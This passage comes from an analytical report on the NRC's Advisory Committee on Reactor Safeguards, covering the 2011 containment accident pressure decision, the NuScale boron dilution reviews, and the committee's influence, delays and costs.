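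Both results can be true. The staff estimated a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that a leak existed before the accident and about the same chance that one would develop during it, for a total of about 2 in 100,000. Multiplying that total by 750 gives 0.015, so the possibility of losing the pressure accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the calculated risk. But if leaks were 100 times as likely, the same calculation would give 1.5, and the total risk would be about two and a half times the staff's estimate.

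The dispute therefore depended heavily on how reliable the leak figures were. Shack accepted that years of operation and testing supported the first figure. The second assumed that seals would leak no more often during an accident than in normal operation. Because the containment wall had more than 100 openings, the second figure implied a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000,000 for each opening. Manufacturers had tested seals under accident conditions, but they had not tested large numbers of them or matched the conditions exactly. The staff's study also left out fires and operator mistakes. The committee did not show that the leak figures were wrong, but it had good reason to ask for a study of each plant.

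### The Commission's choice

In 2008 the commissioners twice told the staff to keep working on its differences with the committee. In June 2010 the commissioners asked for an account of what remained in dispute, and Borchardt, who headed the staff, sent it in January 2011.

The staff conceded that the credit could weaken the separation between barriers. But they argued that the regulations did not require barriers to be independent, and that emergency cooling at many plants already depended on the containment to hold the water. They had adopted the committee's advice to account for uncertainties and margins in the pump calculations. They would not demand a risk study from each plant, because NRC policy allowed that only when special circumstances cast doubt on whether the existing rules gave adequate protection. They also would not ask whether a company could have changed its equipment instead,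 because their job was to judge the safety of what the company proposed.

Borchardt offered the Commission two options. Under the first, the staff would resume two reviews that the dispute had put on hold, use the improved pump guidance, and drop the committee's remaining concerns. Under the second, they would resume the reviews and also study whether the safety benefit of eliminating some or all of the credit justified the cost. This would have taken the equivalent of 2.2 more full-time employees in the 2012 fiscal year. The staff recommended the first option.

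The committee wrote to the Commission on 17 February, calling the credit "a serious compromise of the independence of the prevention and mitigation functions". On 15 March the Commission approved the first option by four votes to one, according to the NRC's *Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System* (2011). (The Fukushima accident had begun four days earlier, but all five commissioners had filled in their vote sheets by 4 March.)

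The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against it and endorsed the committee's approach. George Apostolakis cast the most influential vote on the other side. He had chaired the committee and was still a member when Shack presented its position in 2009. He argued that the essence of defence in depth, the practice of backing up one safety measure with others, was a reasonable balance between preventing core damage, protecting the containment and limiting the consequences. The NRC's guidance listed the independence of barriers, but he did not read that strictly and wanted the staff to clarify the wording. He accepted that "reasonable people may disagree" about whether the credit upset the balance. The three other commissioners in the majority agreed with his reasoning.

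One of them, William Magwood, complained that the issue had taken too long to reach the Commission. But he thought the committee had found gaps in the agency's knowledge, and he recommended research on leaks from older containments during earthquakes, fires and operator actions.

The Commission rejected the committee's main advice, but anyone can read the Commission's reasons and the dissent. The staff's reply to the committee's February letter was less useful because it came 12 days after the Commission had decided. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) 2011 Letter Reports* index dates the reply 27 March.

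### What happened afterwards

In December 2013 the committee asked for more realistic calculations of pump pressure for the US-APWR, a new pressurised-water design. The staff refused, citing the 2011 decision among their reasons. In *Credit for Containment Accident Pressure* (2014), the committee objected that both options in 2011 had concerned power increases at existing reactors. It said that the NRC should not accept the credit for a new reactor without thoroughly assessing feasible alternative designs and fully understanding the risk. It added that the Commission had encouraged applicants for new reactors to make safety functions less dependent on one another. The committee seems to have the stronger case, since the cost of altering a finished plant is a poor reason to accept the same weakness in an unbuilt one.

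In 2009, TVA asked the NRC to defer its review of larger power increases at Browns Ferry's second and third reactors. TVA later sought an increase for all three reactors and dropped the credit. The NRC's *Browns Ferry, Units 1, 2, and 3 Approved Power Uprate Application* lists an August 2016 supplement on eliminating it. The agenda in ACRS's *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant, Units 1, 2, and 3 Extended Power Uprate* (2017) includes 20 minutes for TVA to explain the change to a subcommittee in May 2017. That August, the NRC (2017) announced that it had approved a 14.3 percent increase in the plant's generating capacity.

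According to the formula, a company can do without accident pressure by keeping the water cooler, raising its level, reducing friction in the strainers, or showing that the pumps can run with less inlet pressure. The 2011 decision did not require TVA to do any of these and would have let it apply for the credit. TVA may have wanted to avoid another long argument with the committee, or found the change easy once it was upgrading the plant anyway. Either way, Browns Ferry supports the committee's view that the NRC should ask each company whether it can avoid the credit before granting it.

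## The NuScale reactor and diluted boron, 2020 to 2025

The committee's influence on TVA's decision at Browns Ferry is hard to judge. The record is much fuller for NuScale Power, an Oregon company that changed its reactor in 2020 while the committee was reviewing it. That record includes the committee's letters, the staff's replies and a written dissent by an NRC engineer who thought the changes did not go far enough.

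NuScale applied for design certification at the end of 2016. ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) lists 20 subcommittee meetings and 20 full-committee meetings that dealt with the reactor between March 2016 and July 2020.

### How water in the reactor can lose its boron

A NuScale plant would have up to 12 small reactors, or modules, in one building, each producing about 50 megawatts of electricity. Each module is a reactor vessel inside a close-fitting steel containment vessel, mostly submerged in a large pool. The cooling water circulates without pumps. The core heats the water, which rises through a central chimney (the riser) and flows over the top. It then cools against the steam generator tubes and sinks through the space outside the riser (the downcomer) to the bottom of the core.

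The water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and so helps the control rods limit the chain reaction. The reactor needs the most boron when its fuel is fresh and very little by the end of a fuel cycle.

Emergency cooling depends on five valves, which open on a signal or when they lose electric power. Steam leaves the reactor vessel through vent valves, condenses on the cold wall of the containment, and flows back into the reactor vessel as water through recirculation valves. The core stays cool if one of the three vent valves and one of the two recirculation valves open. This is an attractive arrangement, because it needs neither pumps nor electricity. But steam leaves most of the boron behind, which creates a hazard in four steps:

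1. Water boils in the core, and the boron becomes more concentrated in the core and the riser.
2. The steam condenses elsewhere, on the containment wall or the steam generator tubes, into water with almost no boron.
3. If this water returns slowly and mixes with the water in the core, the reactor stays shut down.
4. If something drives a large amount of it into the core at once, the chain reaction can restart, and the power may rise fast enough to damage the fuel.

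Some invented figures show why mixing matters. Suppose the water starts with 1,000 parts per million of boron, a quarter of it is in the core and riser, and the core needs 600 parts per million to stay shut down. If boiling gathers all the boron into that quarter, the concentration there rises to 4,000 and falls to zero everywhere else. Mixing the core's water with an equal amount of pure water would lower the concentration to 2,000, which is still safe. But if the pure water pushed the core's water up into the riser without mixing, the water in the core would contain no boron.

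A surge might happen when the emergency valves open. If steam leaks from the reactor vessel, nearly pure water collects in the containment, and this water will rush into the vessel if its level is much higher than the water level inside. A surge might also happen hours later, when operators try to refill the reactor and return it to a normal shutdown.

### Who found the problem

The NRC staff asked about diluted water almost two years before NuScale changed the design. The company had argued that no mechanism existed to push a large volume of it into the core. In May 2018 the staff objected that steam would condense in the containment and return through the recirculation valves, and they asked for an analysis of where the boron would go. NuScale answered in September 2018, replaced its answer in July 2019 and expanded it that November. In the last version, NuScale (2019) calculated that boron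 would accumulate in the core over both three days and seven days. The company still identified "no credible means" of sending a large slug of unmixed, boron-free water into the core.

The committee had meanwhile chosen boron dilution as one of five subjects to examine across the whole design, instead of chapter by chapter. Its NuScale subcommittee met on 19 and 20 February 2020 to discuss the company's accident analysis methods. On 27 February NuScale wrote a condition report, an internal record of an error, about dilution that its analyses had missed.

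According to NRC's *NuScale Condition Report* (2020), a set of staff slides, the company had found that a steam leak could send a slug of diluted water into the core when the emergency valves opened. It had also found a second source of diluted water, because if the water level fell below the top of the riser, circulation would stop and steam would condense into the downcomer. The staff's 2018 question had concerned a similar but not identical problem, water returning from the containment after emergency cooling was under way.

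The best evidence about what prompted the condition report comes from two NRC employees who disagreed about whether the reactor was safe. Shanlai Lu, a senior engineer on the staff, wrote in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (2020) that NuScale changed the design to address the committee's comments at a February meeting. He dates the meeting to 18 February and calls it a full-committee meeting, but he probably meant the subcommittee's meeting that week. His supervisor, Rebecca Patton, rejected his technical case in the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, but she also placed the condition report after "ACRS meetings noting the downcomer dilution phenomena".

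The committee's meetings probably led NuScale to find the error. The staff also deserve some credit, because their questions had already made the company model the movement of boron in detail, and a week is a short time to find such a problem from scratch. Lu traced the error to exercises in 2008 and 2015 in which NuScale listed and ranked the physical effects that its analyses had to cover. The public versions of these documents leave out exactly what went wrong because the company treats it as proprietary.

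NuScale told the committee in April that it would change the logic that opens the emergency valves, so that a large difference in water level could not build up first. Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* reports that committee member José March-Leuba complained that month about the proposed fix's reliance on ten valves, which he called "10 single failure points". By 3 June the changes also included holes in the side of the riser, which let borated water keep flowing into the downcomer after the water level has dropped below the top of the riser.

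When the staff tested these changes, they listed accidents that the original plan did not seem to cover, such as the emergency valves opening at slightly different times. They also made NuScale analyse very small leaks without assuming that operators would add boron. In the staff's calculations, one unlikely combination of a small break, unusually cold pool water and unfavourable valve settings could uncover the holes before the valves opened. The staff accepted this because the reactor would stay shut down unless a control rod also stuck.

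The committee more clearly deserves credit for identifying the problem of refilling the reactor. In their slides, the staff credit it with noticing that operators might cause a surge while trying to recover from an accident, and acknowledge that neither NuScale nor the staff had analysed the consequences. Their example starts with a fairly ordinary event, a loss of outside power. The module's backup cooling would then shrink the water until it no longer reached the top of the riser. If the operators injected borated water, normally the safe thing to do, they could restart circulation and sweep diluted water into the core.

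The committee exerted most of this influence before it wrote any letter on the subject. NuScale described its planned change at the meeting of 8 to 10 April, and the committee first set out its concern about the downcomer in a letter on 29 April. The company submitted its main set of changes on 20 May.

### The letters and replies of 2020

The staff replied quite differently to the committee's letters on the steam generator and boron problems. The exchange began with ACRS's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), a letter on the steam generators, and ended with a letter about boron from ACRS (2020).

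| Committee's letter | Committee's position | Staff's reply | Staff's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March, steam generators | Design not yet proven; the proposed later tests and analyses would settle it | 1 May | Agreed |
| 1 June, risk assessment and emergency valves | "Cannot reach a final conclusion" on safety until the boron problem is resolved | 1 July | "Acknowledges the ACRS's viewpoint" |
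| 29 July, final report | Approve the design, but let the committee review three unfinished items later | 25 August | Agreed on approval; "acknowledges the ACRS request" |
| 29 July, boron | Separate conclusions and recommendations on dilution | 25 August | Responded to each; the committee disagreed with three responses |
| 4 November, the staff's boron reply | Recorded its disagreement and deferred the subject to a future licence review | None requested | |

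In most pressurised-water reactors, the coolant flows inside the steam generator tubes. NuScale put the coolant outside and boiled separate water inside long helical tubes. Boiling in a narrow tube can be unstable. A brief dip in the incoming flow lets more of the water turn to steam, which after a delay changes the resistance further along the tube, and the flow may begin to oscillate. The committee worried that such oscillations could wear the tubes against their supports and fatigue their welds. NuScale's preliminary analysis put the stress at some welds above the engineering code's limit, though the company expected a more realistic calculation to show it was below the limit.

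The staff had already proposed leaving the steam generators out of the certification, so that whoever applied to build a plant would have to prove them. The committee endorsed this, but one member, Vesna Dimitrijevic, attached a published disagreement to the letter. She accepted her colleagues' technical findings but thought it premature to certify a reactor with such an important part unproven. The steam generator tubes also help contain radioactive material, and she did not think the NRC could conclude that the containment met its goal without knowing how sound the tubes were.

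In NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), the staff agreed with the committee and explained what a future applicant would have to analyse and test. They did not address Dimitrijevic's objection. (The NRC index of the committee's letters dates this reply to 24 April, a week before the date on the document itself.)

NuScale calculated a 3 in 10 billion chance of core damage per module each year, more than 300,000 times below the NRC's supporting goal of 1 in 10,000. In *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), ACRS objected that the company could not substantiate such a large margin while its risk assessment left out boron dilution. It added that operator errors were likely to contribute significantly to the risk.

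In NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), the staff responded to the committee's refusal to reach a conclusion with a single sentence, which looks dismissive. But the committee had stated its own position, which the staff could hardly accept or reject as they would a recommendation. Elsewhere in the reply, they promised to make sure that the risk assessment reflected NuScale's solution, but they did not say whether they agreed with the committee that approval should depend on solving the problem. Robert Taylor signed the reply for Ho Nieh, who then headed the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation and was the agency's chairman by 2026.

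### Shanlai Lu's dissent

Lu started his own study after hearing the committee's concerns on 3 June. He agreed that the riser holes would keep the boron well mixed until the emergency valves opened. Once the valves opened, however, the water would fall below the holes and the boron in the downcomer would become diluted anyway. He and several colleagues then roughly calculated what would happen if operators added water.

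In the worst case, operators would spray cold water into the pressurizer at the top of the reactor vessel. The spray would condense the steam there, drawing water up from the downcomer and replacing all the water in the core in less than a minute. Lu estimated that this could add about 21 dollars of reactivity. One dollar is enough to take a reactor from a steady chain reaction to one that grows almost instantly. Part of the 21 dollars would only bring the shut-down reactor back to a steady chain reaction, but Lu expected the rest to destroy fuel.

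These preliminary calculations assumed that operators added water one hour after emergency cooling began. NRC's *Implementation Guidance for NCP*, which contains the official record of the dissent, notes that an hour is too short for much dilution. The calculations were therefore stronger evidence that water could surge into the core than that a surge at that moment would be dangerous.

Lu also estimated how often such an accident might damage a core. He took a pipe break that happens once in 1,000 years, assumed that the water contains enough boron for dilution to be dangerous during a third of each fuel cycle, and gave operators a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of making the wrong move. With the higher error rate,

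1/1,000 × 1/3 × 1/100 ≈ 3.3 in 1,000,000 per year

and with the lower rate the result is 0.33 in 1,000,000. (Lu gave the upper end as 33 in 1,000,000, ten times what his inputs produce.) Even the corrected range is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times NuScale's figure. It is also 30 to 300 times below the NRC's goal for core damage. So if Lu was right about the accident, the design could still have met that goal, but the company's extraordinary margin would have mostly disappeared.

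Patton thought the accident was much less likely than this, because the injection system would shut itself off before the downcomer became diluted, and operators would need to take several deliberate steps to restart it, despite procedures that should warn them not to. The NRC's research office had looked for the worst case and found that injecting water into the riser might cause a very rapid surge in power, but only if there was a small leak, control rods did not go in, emergency valves did not open, and operators lowered the pressure by other means and then injected water unusually fast.

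Much of the dispute was about how well the water mixed. NuScale assumed that the water in the core and lower riser would mix completely. Lu assumed instead that only 95 percent of the boron-rich water flowed back to the core. In his calculation, the chain reaction restarted after about 9 hours with one control rod stuck, and after about 20 hours with every rod in. He also objected that NuScale had relied on a Finnish test rig with only about 10 centimetres of water above its fuel, whereas the NuScale reactor has about 3 metres. Patton replied that the Finnish data were used only to show that boron is well mixed above the height where boiling begins, and that other measurements supported mixing in the riser. The research office also cited a range of experiments in which boiling water circulated within itself.

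The staff seem to have had more experimental support, but Lu was right that a small departure from perfect mixing could matter a great deal. An outsider can't evaluate the dispute much further because the public documents omit several assumptions and safety factors as proprietary.

Lu wanted NuScale to add a passive system that would supply boron after an accident, an idea he had first raised in 2018. Patton did not think the reactor needed one, and wrote that the NRC should not impose a particular design change when a company had several ways to meet the rules. On 13 August the division director approved a response that credited Lu with "valid technical concerns" but upheld the staff's evaluation. Lu maintained his dissent, and the NRC released the record.

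He had presented his case to the committee on 8 July, five weeks before his own managers ruled on it. When the committee wrote its final report, it therefore knew that at least one staff specialist thought the design unsafe. The staff also gave the committee extra material on mixing and on possible causes of a surge.

### Why the committee supported approval

On 1 June the committee said that it could not reach a conclusion until the boron problem was resolved to its satisfaction. Eight weeks later it found reasonable assurance that companies could build and operate the reactor without undue risk to the public. By then NuScale and the staff had convinced it that the design changes prevented dangerous dilution until the emergency valves opened, but they had not settled what operators should do afterwards. The committee wrote that boron levels in the downcomer could become too low within a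 few hours of the valves opening, and that a mistake during recovery might damage the core.

The committee was willing to leave this for later because a certification does not allow anyone to build or run a plant. A company would still have to apply for a combined licence, finish the design, write operating procedures and update the risk assessment. The committee would review that application too. It also gave the reactor considerable credit for eliminating many of the accidents that threaten large plants. The reactor has no big pipes connecting its vessel to the steam generators, and its safety systems do not need electric power.

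The committee asked to see three unfinished items again: tests of the emergency valves, a recovery strategy that would not cause a surge, and the updated risk assessment. Valve failure was one of the largest contributors to the calculated risk. NuScale had modified the valves because of earlier tests, but nobody knew how well they would work after long exposure to heat, radiation and boric acid deposits.

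None of these three items was among the parts of the design that the staff proposed to leave open, which were the steam generators, a shield wall, and possible leaks from a system that monitors flammable gas after an accident. This matters because a certification normally settles the matters it covers, and the NRC cannot easily reopen them when a company applies to build. The certification itself left the steam generators open. For recovery from dilution, the committee relied on its next review and on the NRC not having approved any recovery procedures. That gave the committee another chance to object to the procedures, but it would be harder to demand new equipment if no procedure turned out to be good enough.

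The committee and the staff still disagreed about the risk assessment as well. The staff thought it adequate because they did not expect dilution to damage the core. The committee did "not completely agree" and wanted the assessment to include dilution and operator mistakes before anyone received a combined licence.

Some members thought NuScale should have completed its work on the steam generators before certification, as Dimitrijevic had argued in March. The members also disagreed about another way the chain reaction could restart, without dilution. If the most effective control rod stuck and the core cooled down late in a fuel cycle, the reactor could return to about 2 percent of its power after a day or two, so NuScale needed an exemption from an NRC design rule. Most members accepted the exemption because the power would be too low to harm the fuel and operators would have plenty of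 time. Others wanted stronger safety equipment, and all of them agreed that the exemption should not become a precedent.

### March-Leuba's memorandum and the November letter

The staff answered both July letters on 25 August. In its reply on the final report, the head of the staff, Margaret Doane, agreed that the NRC should approve the design with the three exclusions, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. She acknowledged the committee's request to review the unfinished items but did not promise to grant it.

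March-Leuba, who chaired the committee's subcommittee on accident analysis, was not satisfied with the reply on boron. In *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, March-Leuba (2020) observed that the staff based their conclusions on two research papers that neither their safety evaluation nor their presentations to the committee had covered in detail. His memorandum of 19 October to the committee's chairman described three sequences that, to his knowledge, nobody had fully analysed.

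All three involve the moment when rising water reaches the top of the riser. Until then, water moves through the core slowly and has time to mix. Once water spills over the top, natural circulation restarts and can carry any remaining diluted water into the core much faster.

- Operators, or a fault, might add water to the containment. The staff's own evaluation accepted that this could restart the chain reaction. The resulting steam would swell the water in the riser until it overflowed, which could bring in diluted water faster still.
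- The core might stay shut down while the containment filled, but pockets of diluted water could remain high in the downcomer and enter the core when circulation resumed.
- Operators might inject borated water only into the riser. Some would flow back into the bottom of the downcomer, but water around the steam generator tubes might remain diluted.

March-Leuba did not claim that any of these would damage the fuel. He thought it reasonable to wait until a company had designed the rest of the plant, because the answer depended on equipment and procedures that did not yet exist. But he wanted the NRC to review the risk thoroughly before it issued a combined licence, and asked the committee to keep his memorandum on file for that purpose. The memorandum would give a future applicant, and members who had not taken part in 2020, a list of specific accidents to check.

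In a much shorter letter of 4 November, the committee disagreed with the staff's responses to its fourth, fifth and sixth conclusions and recommendations on boron, repeated that it would take up the subject in a future licence review, and did not ask for an answer. It gave no reasons in the letter, although it listed March-Leuba's memorandum among the references. Every document in the exchange is public, but a reader of the November letter would need to find at least two others to learn what the disagreement was about.

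The staff had already replied to the committee's main letters, so another reply would probably have added little. They disagreed about how much analysis the NRC needed before certification, but the committee had already supported certification and could still raise the issue when a company applied to build a plant.

### The 77-megawatt design

NuScale's next application was for a larger module that produces 77 megawatts of electricity, which let the NRC and the committee return to these problems earlier. The company ran new tests of flow oscillations in 2022. The NRC staff insisted on having the measurements before reviewing the company's method of predicting when oscillations begin, so they could compare its predictions with real results. The NRC checked a draft of the application in November 2022, and oscillations and the supports for the steam generator tubes were still among the significant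 topics it raised (NRC, 2022). The agency had not required such evidence before certifying the smaller design because it had left the steam generators out of that certification.

The larger module also has a passive supply of boron, stored in the containment, which dissolves into the condensed steam before the water returns to the reactor vessel. This deals with dilution after the emergency valves open, which the riser holes could not prevent, and is broadly what Lu had asked for. The committee's letters may have encouraged NuScale to add the boron, but the evidence for that is weaker than for the changes of 2020. NuScale also had its own reason to add it, because the higher power of each module would have made it harder to keep the reactor shut down without extra boron.

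The committee continued to review the design as NuScale revised it. ACRS's *NuScale Design-Centered Subcommittee* (2025) is the transcript of a meeting on 18 February 2025. NRC's *Reactor Coolant System and Connecting Systems*, a chapter of the staff's final evaluation, is based on a revision that NuScale submitted in April 2025. The NRC approved the design that May.

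## How often the advice is followed, and what it costs

The NRC rarely rejects the committee's advice outright, by the committee's own count. In its annual report for the 2023 fiscal year, cited by Bowen and colleagues, the committee said the NRC had fully implemented, or would fully implement, about 85 percent of that year's recommendations. It expected the NRC to implement the rest in part. A count for 2011, when the Commission voted against the committee's main advice on accident pressure, would presumably be worse.

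### What the 85 percent counts

Bowen and colleagues do not explain how the committee divides a letter into separate recommendations, or how much the agency must do before a recommendation counts as partly implemented. The committee's report came out in February 2024, less than five months after the fiscal year ended, so some of the 85 percent must be changes the agency had promised but not yet made. A similar count in 1972 would probably have included the committee's advice on failed shutdowns among such promises, but the rule did not come out until 12 years later.

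The committee also seems to assess its own performance. A cover email on NRC's *2006 Current FY Report* (2006) shows that an employee of the committee's office reviewed that year's report with a colleague, who approved it. The same office presumably supplied the 2023 figure. It is also hard to tell whether 2023 was typical, because NRC's *2001 Annual Report* (2001) and NRC's *2017 Annual Report* (2017) list the committee's letters and spending but give no acceptance rate.

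The recommendations vary widely in importance. NRC slides on the APR1400, a large water-cooled reactor, include two examples. The committee wanted the design certification to say explicitly that it covered a single-unit plant running at steady power. It also asked the staff to confirm that a cooling pump could automatically supply the containment sprays when the usual spray pump lost its water supply. A simple percentage of recommendations followed would count these equally, although the first concerns wording and the second could matter in an accident.

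The staff may also have agreed with the advice before they received it. If the committee counts endorsements, such as its support for the Hermes permits, as recommendations, they will raise the rate. Repeated advice could also distort the rate. The 2006 list of 37 letters includes two on debris that might block emergency pumps, two on instruments for monitoring accidents and two on Grand Gulf. Depending on the method, advice given twice might count as one success, two successes, or a refusal followed by a success.

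Outsiders could check all this by reading each letter alongside its reply, since the letters and most of the replies are public and the committee issued only 22 reports in fiscal 2023. They would need to read the documents themselves because NRC's *ACRS 2023 Letter Reports* (2023), like the 2020 index, leaves some reply entries blank and does not show what the staff agreed to in the other replies.

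### Equal rates and unequal effects

Even a careful count of implemented recommendations would not measure influence. Suppose two committees each advise on one reactor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per year. Each makes 20 recommendations, and the agency implements 17 fully and 3 partly, so both committees have a full implementation rate of 85 percent.

The 17 recommendations from the first committee that the agency follows either correct wording or call for tests that the staff had already planned. The other three concern an emergency valve that might stick. The agency orders a study but does not change the valve, so the risk stays at 10 in 1,000,000.

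Sixteen of the second committee's successes are equally minor corrections, but the 17th is a redesigned valve that cuts the risk to 5 in a million. The three recommendations that the agency only partly implements concern the layout of a manual.

The first committee could raise the share of its advice that is followed to 100 percent by dropping its advice about the valve, but the reactor would be no safer. Suppose a third committee asks about the valve at a public meeting, and the company replaces it before anyone drafts a letter. This committee also halves the risk, but it has no recommendation to count. Much of what happened with NuScale in 2020 followed this pattern.

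Some of the committee's most useful advice would be hard to classify as followed or rejected. According to Nuclear News, the committee was the first to raise the danger of a tsunami after a major earthquake, in its 1964 report on a reactor proposed for Malibu, California. Its consultants disagreed about how high the water might rise. The committee wanted the emergency power supply placed high enough, waterproofed, and able to run the containment sprays and cool the core if all normal power failed. Opponents then defeated the project, largely over earthquake safety, so there is no finished plant to show whether the advice would have been followed.

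The committee's work on debris is another awkward case. When insulation clogs the pump strainers, as it did at Barsebäck, an obvious remedy is a bigger strainer. The committee was the first to recognise that a bigger strainer might also let more fibre through, which could cause trouble further along. It was also first to raise the effects of chemical reaction products and of mats of fibre and particles forming on the screens. Here the committee's contribution was to show that the problem was larger than the staff had thought, and that the remedy could have side effects. (As an insider's account, the Nuclear News article is likelier to include successes like these than advice that led nowhere.)

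Measuring the committee's effect requires knowing what the NRC would have done without it. The law requires the committee to review every application for a new power reactor, so researchers cannot compare reviewed applications with similar unreviewed ones. They have to rely on detailed case histories, which depend on who wrote things down and when.

### AP1000 and the value of finding little

Most reviews have less dramatic results than NuScale's redesign. In March 2002 Westinghouse applied for certification of the AP1000, a larger version of its AP600 reactor. The committee had reviewed the AP600 in 1998, so it concentrated on the changes Westinghouse had made to increase power. It discussed the AP1000 at 19 meetings and concluded that most of its earlier findings still applied. In an interim letter in March 2004, it asked for more analysis in several areas. The staff proposed ways to resolve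 these issues, and by July the committee was satisfied.

Bowen and colleagues say that Westinghouse updated the design, but they do not identify any major change. The review clearly added a second opinion on the staff's evaluation. An academic at Duke University had raised concerns about the reactor. The committee considered one of the technical issues and decided that the values Westinghouse had used were cautious enough. This answer to a critic favoured the company, but it was worth more than the same answer from the company or the staff because it came from experts who had not written the evaluation and had no need to defend it.

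A more recent example is the Palisades plant in Michigan, which shut in 2022 and whose owner later wanted to restart it. No closed American nuclear plant had restarted before. People from Michigan called in to the committee's public meeting on 3 September 2025 with their worries. The plant's steam generator tubes had cracks. The committee found the restart plan sound, but said that conditions peculiar to Palisades might have made the cracking more common, and advised the staff on how to deal with it. Bowen and colleagues think that public meetings like this one increase public confidence, but they concede that the effect is hard to measure and offer no survey or other data on it.

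Reviews do seem to yield less when companies build the same design again. The committee made many specific recommendations when it reviewed the first combined licence for AP1000 reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The applicant revised its application in response to the one on uncertainty in measuring the reactor's power, and the staff explained why they would handle limits for debris inside the containment differently. The committee had no recommendations for the fourth AP1000 project to receive a licence, William States Lee in South Carolina.

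### Three to 11 percent of the time

The best data on delay also come from Bowen and colleagues, who used the NRC's published dates to divide each new-reactor licence and permit case since 2000 into stages. The stage they attribute to the committee starts when the staff complete an advanced draft of their safety evaluation and ends when the committee issues its report. They treat the length of this stage as roughly the minimum time the review adds, since the staff normally publish the final evaluation afterwards.

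| Type of application | Cases | Months from advanced draft to committee's report | Months from acceptance to permit or licence | Committee's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits | 6 | 2.4 (average) | 45 (average) | 5.3% |
| Combined licences | 8 | 2.5 (average) | 85 (average) | 2.9% |
| Hermes construction permit | 1 | 3.1 | about 24 | 12.7% |
| Hermes 2 construction permit | 1 | 1.4 | about 14 | 9.8% |

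The two Hermes permits average 11.3 percent, which is the upper end of the study's headline range of 3 to 11 percent. According to the summary, the shares for early site permits and combined licences include the NRC's responses, but the calculated figures omit them. The staff took an average of 1.4 months to respond to the committee's reports on combined licences. Adding that time would raise the share for combined licences from 2.9 to 4.6 percent, which is still small.

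The committee's stage averaged 1.6 months for the five early site permits on which it recommended no action, but the study's averages imply that it took about six months for Grand Gulf, the exception. That stage alone took up 16 percent of the total licensing time, or 24 percent with the 3.7 months before the final evaluation included. The NRC's 2006 list suggests that during those months the staff went back to the applicant and the committee then returned to the subject. The committee wrote about the site on 23 December 2005 and again on 14 April 2006, the second time specifically about transport accidents on the Mississippi.

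It would be unfair to blame the committee for all of that time, because the staff need a while to finish an evaluation whatever the committee says. One of the other five sites waited 5.2 months at the same point. The combined licences show this even better. The committee raised four issues about the Fermi 3 project in Michigan, and the final evaluation followed 1.9 months later. It raised none about William States Lee, where the final evaluation took 7.6 months. (Bowen and colleagues give the average for all eight projects as 10.9 months, but the individual figures they list average 4.3.)

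For anyone trying to speed up licensing, the number of months the committee takes is more informative than its percentage of the total, which depends on how long everything else takes. Dominion, the utility behind the North Anna project in Virginia, applied in 2007 with one reactor design, switched to another in 2010 and switched back in 2013. Changes like these lengthen the total and so reduce the committee's share. The committee took less time over Hermes 2 than over the average combined licence, but its share was more than three times as large because the NRC handled the whole application quickly. If the agency could issue a combined licence in 18 months and the committee still took 2.5 months, the committee's share would be 14 percent.

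The study also leaves out design certifications, where the committee often does its hardest work. Five of the eight combined licences were for the AP1000, a design the committee had already discussed at those 19 meetings, and the 2.9 percent excludes that time. The method does not capture delay earlier in a review either. The committee may hold subcommittee meetings before the advanced draft exists, and it wrote interim letters on earlier drafts for North Anna and the South Texas project. Preparing for these could have slowed the staff down, but could also have saved time by exposing problems early.

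Subcommittee hours also varied widely. The first five early site permits each needed a single subcommittee meeting of four or eight hours, while the sixth, for Clinch River in Tennessee, needed five meetings and 23 hours. South Texas had 22 subcommittee meetings. The committee spent about 53 hours in subcommittee on Hermes but 19 on Hermes 2, which used the same type of reactor. Both are test reactors, which the NRC holds to less stringent standards, and the reviews covered only their construction permits. These reviews are a poor guide to how long the committee would take to review a full operating licence for a new kind of power reactor.

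### About $5 million a year, plus an unknown amount

The committee's direct costs are easier to establish. Bowen and colleagues collected figures for four fiscal years, and the NRC's 2001 report gives an earlier figure.

| Fiscal year | Reports | Full and subcommittee meetings | Support staff (full-time equivalent) | Cost | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34 | 55 | 20.8 | $3.4 million | $101,000 |
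| 2014 | 30 | 71 | 33 | $6.0 million | $200,000 |
| 2017 | 29 | 72 | 30 | $6.3 million | $218,000 |
| 2020 | 30 | 55 | 25 | $5.5 million | $183,000 |
| 2023 | 22 | 57 | 23 | $5.4 million | $245,000 |

American consumer prices rose by roughly 70 percent between 2001 and 2023, so the committee cost slightly less in real terms in 2023 than in 2001. It also produced a third fewer reports, so the real cost of each rose by about 40 percent. The committee did not necessarily become less efficient, since reports vary so much in difficulty. In 2023, 15 percent of the money went to the members, and 73 percent paid for the NRC employees who support them.

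An average per report is a poor estimate for any particular review. Another rough method is to divide the 2023 budget by that year's 57 meetings, which gives about $95,000 per meeting. A technical report that needs one subcommittee meeting and one full committee meeting would cost about $190,000. A review on the scale of South Texas, with 22 subcommittee meetings and at least one full committee meeting, would cost about $2.2 million. These estimates are crude because a full committee meeting lasts several days and usually covers several subjects, but they fit the study's guess that skipping a review would save between hundreds of thousands and millions of dollars in direct costs.

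None of this includes what applicants spend on preparing for meetings, travelling to them and answering questions, or the time NRC staff spend on the same work. Bowen and colleagues think these costs may equal or exceed the committee's own budget. They asked the NRC for the staff hours on recent construction permits, and the agency replied that it did not have that level of detail. The omission matters to companies because the NRC bills applicants for its staff's time, whereas it spreads the committee's own costs across the annual fees that licence holders pay. A company may therefore pay for both its own engineers and the regulator's to prepare for a meeting.

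### The case that it is too much

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, is much more critical. In a July 2025 paper that Bowen and colleagues quote, it called the committee's reviews "lengthy" and "often redundant" to the staff's work, and said they impose a high administrative burden for little safety value.

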